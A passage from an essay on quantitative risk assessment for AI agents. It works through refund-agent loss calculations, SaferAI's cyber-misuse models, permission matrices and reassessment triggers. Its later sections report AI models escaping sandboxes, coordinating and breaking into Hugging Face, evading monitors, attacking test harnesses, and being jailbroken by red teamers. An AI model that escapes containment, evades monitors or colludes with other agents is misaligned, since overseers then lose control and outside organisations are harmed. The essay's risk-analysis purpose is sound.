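The refund formula uses one catch rate for all errors. Suppose that 63 of the 73 unrecovered errors cost $500 each and the other 10 cost $11,450 each, for the same total of $146,000. Reviewers catch 90% of the small errors, which are duplicate refunds, but only 20% of the large ones, which come from fraudsters with convincing paperwork.

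These reviewers catch 80% of errors overall, so the formula predicts a loss of $29,200. The real loss is 6.3 × $500 + 8 × $11,450, or $94,750. Every input is correct on average, but the prediction is less than a third of the real loss because the errors that get through are the expensive ones. The assessor can avoid this by estimating small and large errors in separate chains.

Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an attack on a company needs ten steps to succeed. Half of companies have weak defences, and each step succeeds against them 90% of the time. The other half have strong defences, and each step succeeds against them 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But the attack succeeds against 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the companies with weak defences and almost none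 of the others, so its success rate across all companies is about 17%.

The correct rule for two steps, A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

In this example, an attacker who has completed the first step is probably inside a weak company, so the second step succeeds 82% of the time instead of 50%. An assessor should ask how often a step succeeds after the earlier ones have succeeded. The same applies to controls, since Anthropic's reviewers were more likely to miss a command that its automated check had also missed.

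Dependence between the inputs also changes the ranges. If fraudsters discover a weakness in the refund agent, they may make errors more frequent and the resulting losses larger and harder to recover. In the extreme case where all three inputs always rise and fall together, the 90% range widens from $17,000–$820,000 to $5,500–$2.6 million.

### What an expected loss can hide

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes the refund agent pay out $2,000 by mistake on every task for a day, and the company recovers none of it. That day would cost $4 million, but it raises the expected annual loss by only $40,000, from $146,000 to $186,000. A company that sets aside $186,000 a year would have about $40,000 more than it needs in a normal year, but would be almost $4 million short in a year when the faulty update happens. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such day is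 almost 10%.

The assessor should therefore also report the probability of a loss that the company couldn't survive. Financial firms often use "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed in only a given share of years, such as 5%. At that level, the measure would not reflect the faulty update, because it happens in only 1% of years. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of years, does include the update and is about $946,000 here.

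The $200 cap reduces the cost of the bad day to $400,000. A limit on total refunds per hour would reduce it much further but would do little about the usual errors, which happen about once every two and a half days. An assessor who compared controls only by expected loss might not consider such a limit.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers apply the same kind of arithmetic to much larger systems, under the name probabilistic risk assessment. The method became prominent in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability that a sequence of failures will damage a reactor core. It works well for systems made of parts with known failure rates. For example, engineers can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers, and combine their failure rates according to how the parts are connected.

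*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why multiplying frequencies and probabilities doesn't carry over directly to advanced AI. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts with their own failure rates. Developers also keep changing their models, and a model may fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram.

In this framework, assessors start with a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings let it do. They trace how each could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, rather than giving exact probabilities, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then compiles the estimates into a report card.

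Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the framework's suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Each probability is conditional on the one before, which is the right way to handle dependence, but the errors multiply too. If assessors know each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, they know the product only to within a factor of 1,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the uncertainty is still a factor of about 50.

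Broad bands reflect this uncertainty better than a figure such as 0.37%. They also improve on ordinary ratings from 1 to 5 if each level represents ten times as much as the one below, because adding two levels is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, and the result has a meaning. The bands are still as coarse as the boxes of a risk matrix, though. If each spans a factor of ten, two risks with the same bands can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

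### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on harm from AI. It presents nine models of cyber attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates annual damage in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

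The researchers first estimated the risk without useful AI. For one of the models, in which small criminal groups hold the data of medium-sized companies to ransom, they arrived at these values:

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | Separate ranges for each step |
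| Ransom payment per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about 128 successful attacks and $104 million in damage a year. Murray and colleagues instead fit a distribution to each estimate and run a Monte Carlo simulation, because the product of the most likely values isn't the average when the ranges are lopsided.

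The 6.4% is itself the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including breaking in (60%), running code (50%), spreading through the network (65%) and encrypting the data (80%). Experts estimate each probability assuming the previous step succeeded. The researchers try to count each circumstance only once. They don't make evading the company's defences a separate step because the other steps already reflect it. The ransom figure already allows for the 70% of victims who don't pay, so they don't count refusal to pay again in the probability of success.

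The figure of ten criminal groups comes from another chain of estimates, and these are weaker. The researchers assume that eight large ransomware operations have 700 partner groups between them. They then estimate how many of these are the right size, attack medium-sized companies, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through a known software flaw. They chose 40% for the share that both steal and encrypt data, as the most directly usable figure. Their sources' figures for the share of ransomware cases with data theft range from 30% to 96%, partly because the sources measured different things. A higher figure could have doubled the damage estimate.

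### How the experts estimated the effect of AI

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty in Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

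Collecting the estimates takes a lot of work. The ransomware model alone needed 50 from each expert, and only nine of the 43 people invited took part. The other eight models rely on five expert personas simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers a human expert checked for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, the human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts also predicted a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times what the simulated experts predicted. Agreement on the probabilities therefore gives little assurance that the damage estimates will agree, since the number of attackers isn't capped at 1 as a probability is.

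When the simulation combines the human estimates, it draws all the factors from one expert at a time. This preserves the dependence between factors, since an expert who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect more of their attacks to succeed. Mixing one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of their success rate would make extreme results look rarer than either expert believes.

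In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage. A system that could solve every task in both tests increased it further. No single factor explained the increases across all the models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. Existing AI increased the estimate most for amateur phishing. That result is plausible, but it comes from simulated experts, and neither test measures the ability to deceive people.

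The estimated damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent reduction in risk arose because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimate without AI, which lowered the average even where the best guess hardly changed.

The models also assume that defenders don't improve and that attackers have full access to the AI system. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, split one step into the probability of getting access to the AI's capabilities and the probability of success with that access. Murray and colleagues leave out the access factor because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. A developer that wants to estimate how much its safeguards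 reduce risk would need to restore this factor. If a safeguard kept out three in four attackers, the factor would be 0.25, and the developer could test the safeguard to support or revise that number.

Extreme losses are another gap. The experts estimated averages and the uncertainty around them, and the researchers acknowledge that people find it hard to allow for rare catastrophes when they estimate averages. The researchers suggest modelling those losses separately.

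### Whether guesses are better than points

The obvious objection is that multiplying guesses produces another guess, and stating it in dollars makes it look like a measurement. The SaferAI researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that breaking a risk into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate, but experts may imagine different versions of each one, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could really happen.

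The reply is that point scores contain the same guesses in a form that nobody can check. A scheme such as AIVSS, which gives autonomy the same weight as nine other traits, implies a judgement about how much autonomy matters but doesn't express it in losses or probabilities. If someone estimates that reviewers catch 80% of errors, a colleague can dispute the figure and the company can test it by planting errors. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of ten times as much damage is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast that damage will rise "significantly".

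They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field he knew well, and it doesn't show that reviewers notice small errors. The SaferAI team also worries that reviewers who see a finished model may shift their own estimates towards its values.

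The reply is convincing in the refund agent's case. The company can count its tasks, read its refund records and measure the error rate in a trial. A month of 60,000 tasks would produce about 12 errors if the rate is 1 in 5,000, which is enough to rule out the extremes of the range. The cap is also the better choice under most plausible values, so the company can act before it knows them precisely.

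Nobody can run such a trial for state espionage with a future AI system. A multiplied estimate can still show which assumption matters most and where two experts disagree. But the total may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell. The estimate should always appear with its range and main assumptions.

### Problems that remain open

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford, lists what researchers have yet to work out. Its caution about these methods is more telling because its authors include people who developed both the SaferAI models and the framework for probabilistic risk assessment.

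With little historical data, one problem is building models that cover enough of the ways harm can occur and how these affect one another. The nine cyber models treat each attack separately, although one criminal may sell stolen passwords to another who uses them to demand a ransom. Adding the damage from two such models could count the same losses twice.

Another problem is how to combine different kinds of evidence. A company that uses AI to process refunds might have a test that shows 1 error in 5,000 tasks, a pilot with 3 errors in 5,000, and customer complaints. The test may be too easy, the pilot is small, and customers rarely report overpayments. Ziosi and colleagues find no settled method for combining these sources for advanced AI, where the evidence also includes experiments on how much a model helps people do harm.

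They also ask how to present an estimate so that it helps with a decision but still shows the uncertainty and the different paths to harm. A single number is easy to compare but can give a false sense of precision, especially when an organisation uses it to compare very different risks.

Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express in numbers. The refund formula leaves out discrimination against customers because it counts only what the company loses. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds more often to customers who write in a second language, the formula records no loss.

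## Deciding what the estimate permits and when to reassess

A company that expects its refund agent to lose $146,000 a year still has to decide whether to run it. It can accept the risk, refuse the deployment, or change a modifier and estimate again. To choose, it needs limits on the risk it will accept, and it should set them before it sees the estimate. Otherwise it will be tempted to set them just above the estimate.

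Suppose the company requires an expected loss below $50,000 a year and rules out any event that has at least a 1% chance a year and would cost more than $1 million. Without controls, the agent fails both requirements. Its expected loss is $186,000 a year once the assessor includes the faulty update, and the update itself would cost $4 million. With refunds capped at $200 per customer, the expected loss falls to $18,600 and the update would cost $400,000. The company can accept the agent in that configuration and at that volume.

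Those figures use single values. With the ranges given earlier for the error rate and the share of errors the company can't recover, there is about a 12% chance that the expected loss exceeds $50,000 even with the cap. The company could reduce that risk by starting at 200 tasks a day instead of 2,000, which would keep the expected loss under $11,000 a year even with every input at its worst value. Three months at that volume would produce about 18 errors at the highest plausible rate and about one at the lowest, so the company could estimate the error rate much better before raising the volume.

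A monetary limit works less well for the hospital, because the hospital gets the savings while the patients bear the harm. A fairer limit is that the agent should do no worse than the clerks. At the clerks' error rate, the memory clinic would have 2 to 4 missed appointments a year, compared with 2 to 32 for the agent. The agent may be as good as the clerks or eight times worse, so the hospital should run the trial before deciding.

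Refusal is right when the risk stays above the limit even under the strictest settings that leave the agent worth using. If a nurse had to check every chemotherapy cancellation, and checking took as long as cancelling, the hospital would gain nothing from the agent.

### Changing a modifier before changing the model

A deployer usually rents its model and can't retrain it, but it can often change the agent's permissions the same day. Switching the email agent to a model that follows half as many planted instructions would halve the agent's expected loss of €200,000 a year, while withdrawing access to the archive would cut that loss to €2,000.

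The restriction slows some work. If the worker needs an old contract 300 times a year and takes ten minutes to find each one, that is 50 hours, or €2,000 at €40 an hour. In a company that needs 30,000 old contracts a year, the same restriction would cost €200,000, slightly more than it saves. That company should try a narrower restriction, such as allowing access only to the folder of the customer who wrote.

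Some changes make an agent both safer and more useful. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a guide to granting authority to AI agents in security teams, describes an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. A person should approve each removal if the agent deletes messages permanently. If it quarantines them instead, the agent can handle routine removals alone, because an administrator can restore a legitimate message.

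Using a better model matters more when the agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job. A payments agent has to be able to make payments, so the company can limit the amounts and recipients but can't remove the permission altogether.

### One model under different safeguards

Developers face the same choice when they release a model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and was available at launch only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

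Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same underlying capability, so a successful misuse of either could be equally severe. Vetting the users of Mythos 5.1 should reduce the number of malicious attempts, and the safeguards on Fable 5.1 reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds.

An automated check screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and passes anything related to hacking to another model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. It infers this from test tasks that consistently triggered the checks, but an attacker will try to avoid triggering them. The conclusion depends heavily on the checks, because without them Fable 5.1 built working attacks in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of the Firefox browser with some protections removed.

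Anthropic contracted two outside firms to attack these safeguards and published the results itself. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers produced one by combining harmless-looking work from Fable 5.1 with work from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, and that assumption is the one most worth testing. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

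The safeguards also block some harmless work. Anthropic reports that this happens less often than it did with Fable 5 at launch, but more often than with Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers can use its strongest hacking functions. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well OpenAI chose them.

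According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges in tests by the security lab Irregular, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results support OpenAI's claim of a large increase in capability, but not its finding that Astra can defeat hardened systems. If OpenAI has overestimated Astra, the restriction keeps defenders from doing some useful work for a while. That would be much less harmful than releasing everything and then finding that the estimate was correct.

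OpenAI's test results for Astra's behaviour are harder to generalise. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and outsiders have beaten its safeguards before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a single method that made GPT-5.5 answer every malicious query OpenAI had supplied.

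OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulations, Astra misbehaved more often than earlier OpenAI models, so a deployer shouldn't assume OpenAI's 0% result will hold in another setting.

Automated monitors also check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a catch rate measured on Sol applies to Astra.

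### OWASP's grid for screening agents

A company that uses such models also has to ask whether it can supervise what it has deployed. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes a grid that OWASP published in June for this purpose. One side shows what kind of AI the company uses:

- AT0: tools that staff use without approval
- AT1: assistants inside a vendor's product
- AT2: AI platforms connected to the company's data
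- AT3: agents that staff build without programming
- AT4: agents that write and run code
- AT5: agents that the company builds itself

The other side shows how well the company governs its agents. At level 0, the company doesn't recognise the risks specific to agents. At level 1, it runs pilots without defined limits. At level 2, it has written policies and requires a person to be involved in high-impact decisions. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring and a way to pause agents.

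Each combination is rated green, yellow or red. If an agent's combination is red, the company can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the company's existing controls are enough.

The grid is a quick way to find agents whose supervision hasn't kept up with their adoption level, but an agent in a green cell still needs an estimate. The adoption levels are a poor guide to harm. An agent that a hospital builds to sort letters is at AT5 even if it can't send or delete anything. An email agent on a vendor's platform may be at AT2 and still be able to send the whole contract archive to a stranger. Level 2 governance also requires a person in the loop but doesn't measure how many errors that person catches.

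### A permission record with an expiry date

Zeltser's matrix is more detailed, with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. It sets a separate autonomy level for each of five kinds of action: read, write, send, spend and delete. At level 0 the AI plays no part, and at level 1 it only advises. At level 2 a person approves each action, at level 3 the agent acts within set limits, and at level 4 a person checks its actions afterwards.

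For the email agent, a row might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read: level 3, only the folder of the customer who wrote. Send: level 3 to existing contacts, level 2 to new addresses. Delete: level 0 |
| Accountable person | Head of customer service |
| Gate | A worker approves every message to a new address |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The agent sends one customer's terms to another. An automated check compares attachments with the recipient |
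| Trigger and expiry | Any confirmed leak, new tool or new model reopens the decision. The row expires after six months |

If an action falls under two kinds, the lower level applies. An agent also may not gain authority by asking another agent to act, so the email agent may not ask the accounts agent to pay an invoice. The company has to enforce both rules in its software, because writing them in a table doesn't stop an agent from breaking them.

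An agent's autonomy can be increased or reduced based on its record. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser suggests that the phishing agent might lose some autonomy after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. In the guide's sample rows, one or two quarters without errors are grounds for giving an agent more autonomy, but this is weak evidence if the agent acts rarely. If it disconnects 30 computers from the network in a quarter without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. The row should specify a number of actions as well as a period.

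When a row expires, every permission above level 2 drops to level 2 until the accountable person renews the row. Zeltser intends the extra approvals to be annoying enough to prompt a renewal. But they could make the agent less safe, because a tired worker who has to approve everything may miss more than an automated check. The company should keep the automated check running after the row expires, or pause the workflow.

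### Agents that were not isolated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI runs its hacking tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switches off some safeguards to see what a model can do. The risk of such a test depends heavily on the isolation, which had failed weeks before the break-in.

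The agents got their software packages from a shared service with its own internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, they first messaged one another on that service on 12 May and first gained unintended internet access through it on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this activity around then. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the service to communicate, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

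After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It revoked their credentials, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage hadn't understood that agents were exchanging messages.

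| What the safety of the test depended on | What was true | How the estimate should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents couldn't reach the open internet | They could reach it through the shared service | Higher severity, because outsiders could now be harmed |
| Each agent worked alone | Agents shared a credential and exchanged discoveries | Higher severity, because one agent's way out was open to the others |
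| Agents would stop when they couldn't solve a task | Many persisted, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Higher likelihood for tasks with no known solution |
| The repairs had restored the isolation | Agents found another route within a day or so | Likelihood kept high until someone had tried to defeat the repairs |
| Staff would notice and intervene in time | Staff let one test continue, and detected the July activity six days after the break-in | Higher severity, because damage grows until someone stops it |

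Falsely assuming that agents worked alone can make the expected number of escapes far too low. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. If the agents can't communicate, about one gets out on average. If every agent can follow the first, the average is about 840. An assessor who estimated only the probability of an escape would get 70% in both cases.

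*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message system and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had asked for an examination of only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the agreed scope left out the safeguards and the planned repairs. The examination therefore didn't cover OpenAI's claim, based on its own later testing, that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the incident. Even if the claim is correct, it lowers the estimate only for the products, because the agents under test ran without those safeguards.

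OpenAI eventually reassessed its internal work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The company also paused some training for two weeks. But the assumption about internet access had been false since 26 May, so OpenAI could have reassessed the work before the attack.

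Anthropic's misconfigured tests, in which Claude models gained access to three real organisations, were based on a similar false assumption that the environment was isolated. When a company assumed to be simulated is real, the severity of an attack rises from almost nothing to whatever that company can lose, even if the model behaves the same way.

Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said the incidents had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Raising the rating was sensible, since someone who finds one false assumption should expect others. But readers can't tell from the two labels whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

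After the unsanctioned actions in its own hacking exercise, AISI also made security changes to its testing. On 1 October it published an update on those changes and the work that remained.

### Events that reopen an assessment

A decision to accept a risk holds only under the conditions used in the estimate. The assessor should list the events that would change those conditions and name the person who must act on each.

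| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Everything it can now reach, and the worst action there |
| It gets new data | The severity of a leak, and whether strangers can write to the new source |
| The supplier changes the model | The error rate and the response to planted instructions |
| Volume rises | The number of errors a year and the cost of the worst day |
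| Someone removes an approval step | The share of errors that still get caught |
| An incident or near miss occurs | The assumption that proved false, in every assessment that uses it |

An increase in volume is easy to overlook because it can happen without anyone changing the agent. If the capped refund agent went from 2,000 to 6,000 tasks a day, its expected loss would rise from $18,600 to $55,800 and the faulty update would cost $1.2 million. Both figures would then exceed the company's limits.

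A company should test a new model on enough cases before lowering its estimate of the harm. The current email agent follows 2 in 100 planted instructions. If its replacement follows none of 100 in a test, the replacement's true rate could still be as high as 3%, so the company can't yet claim an improvement. Until it runs a larger test, the company should keep the old estimate or use a higher one.

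An assessor who reopens an assessment can keep the parts that the change doesn't affect. When the email agent gets access to a new folder, the assessor can keep the rate of planted instructions and revise the severity of a leak, as long as strangers can't write to the folder. Zeltser recommends measuring how long the company takes to reopen a decision after such an event, and how long it then takes to change the agent's settings. An expiry date is still necessary because some events, such as a supplier's change to a default setting, go unnoticed.

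### Questions for a reviewer

*Trust, Then Autonomy*, an essay on AI in security work, suggests asking how far the damage would spread if the product made a wrong decision at 3 a.m., and how to reverse it. The questions below apply this approach to a whole assessment.

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Who is harmed, how, and over what period? | "Data leakage: medium" |
| Where does the error rate come from? | A developer's test with different tools or safeguards |
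| Which part of the estimate does each modifier change? | Two modifiers raise the estimate for the same reason |
| What can the agent reach? | A list of the tools that the company meant to give it |
| How many errors does the reviewer stop? | "A person approves everything" |
| Who has tried to defeat the isolation? | A diagram of the network |
| Who can undo the worst action, and how fast? | "We have backups", but nobody has restored one |
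| What could make several protections fail together? | The assessor multiplied their failure rates without checking |
| What limit did the estimate have to meet? | Someone set the limit after seeing the estimate |
| Which modifiers did the company try changing? | It considered only accepting the risk or buying a better model |
| Who bears the loss? | The figures include only the company's own costs |
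| What would reopen the decision, and who is watching for it? | "We review it every year" |
| When did the company last reduce an agent's permissions? | Never, although its records show incidents |
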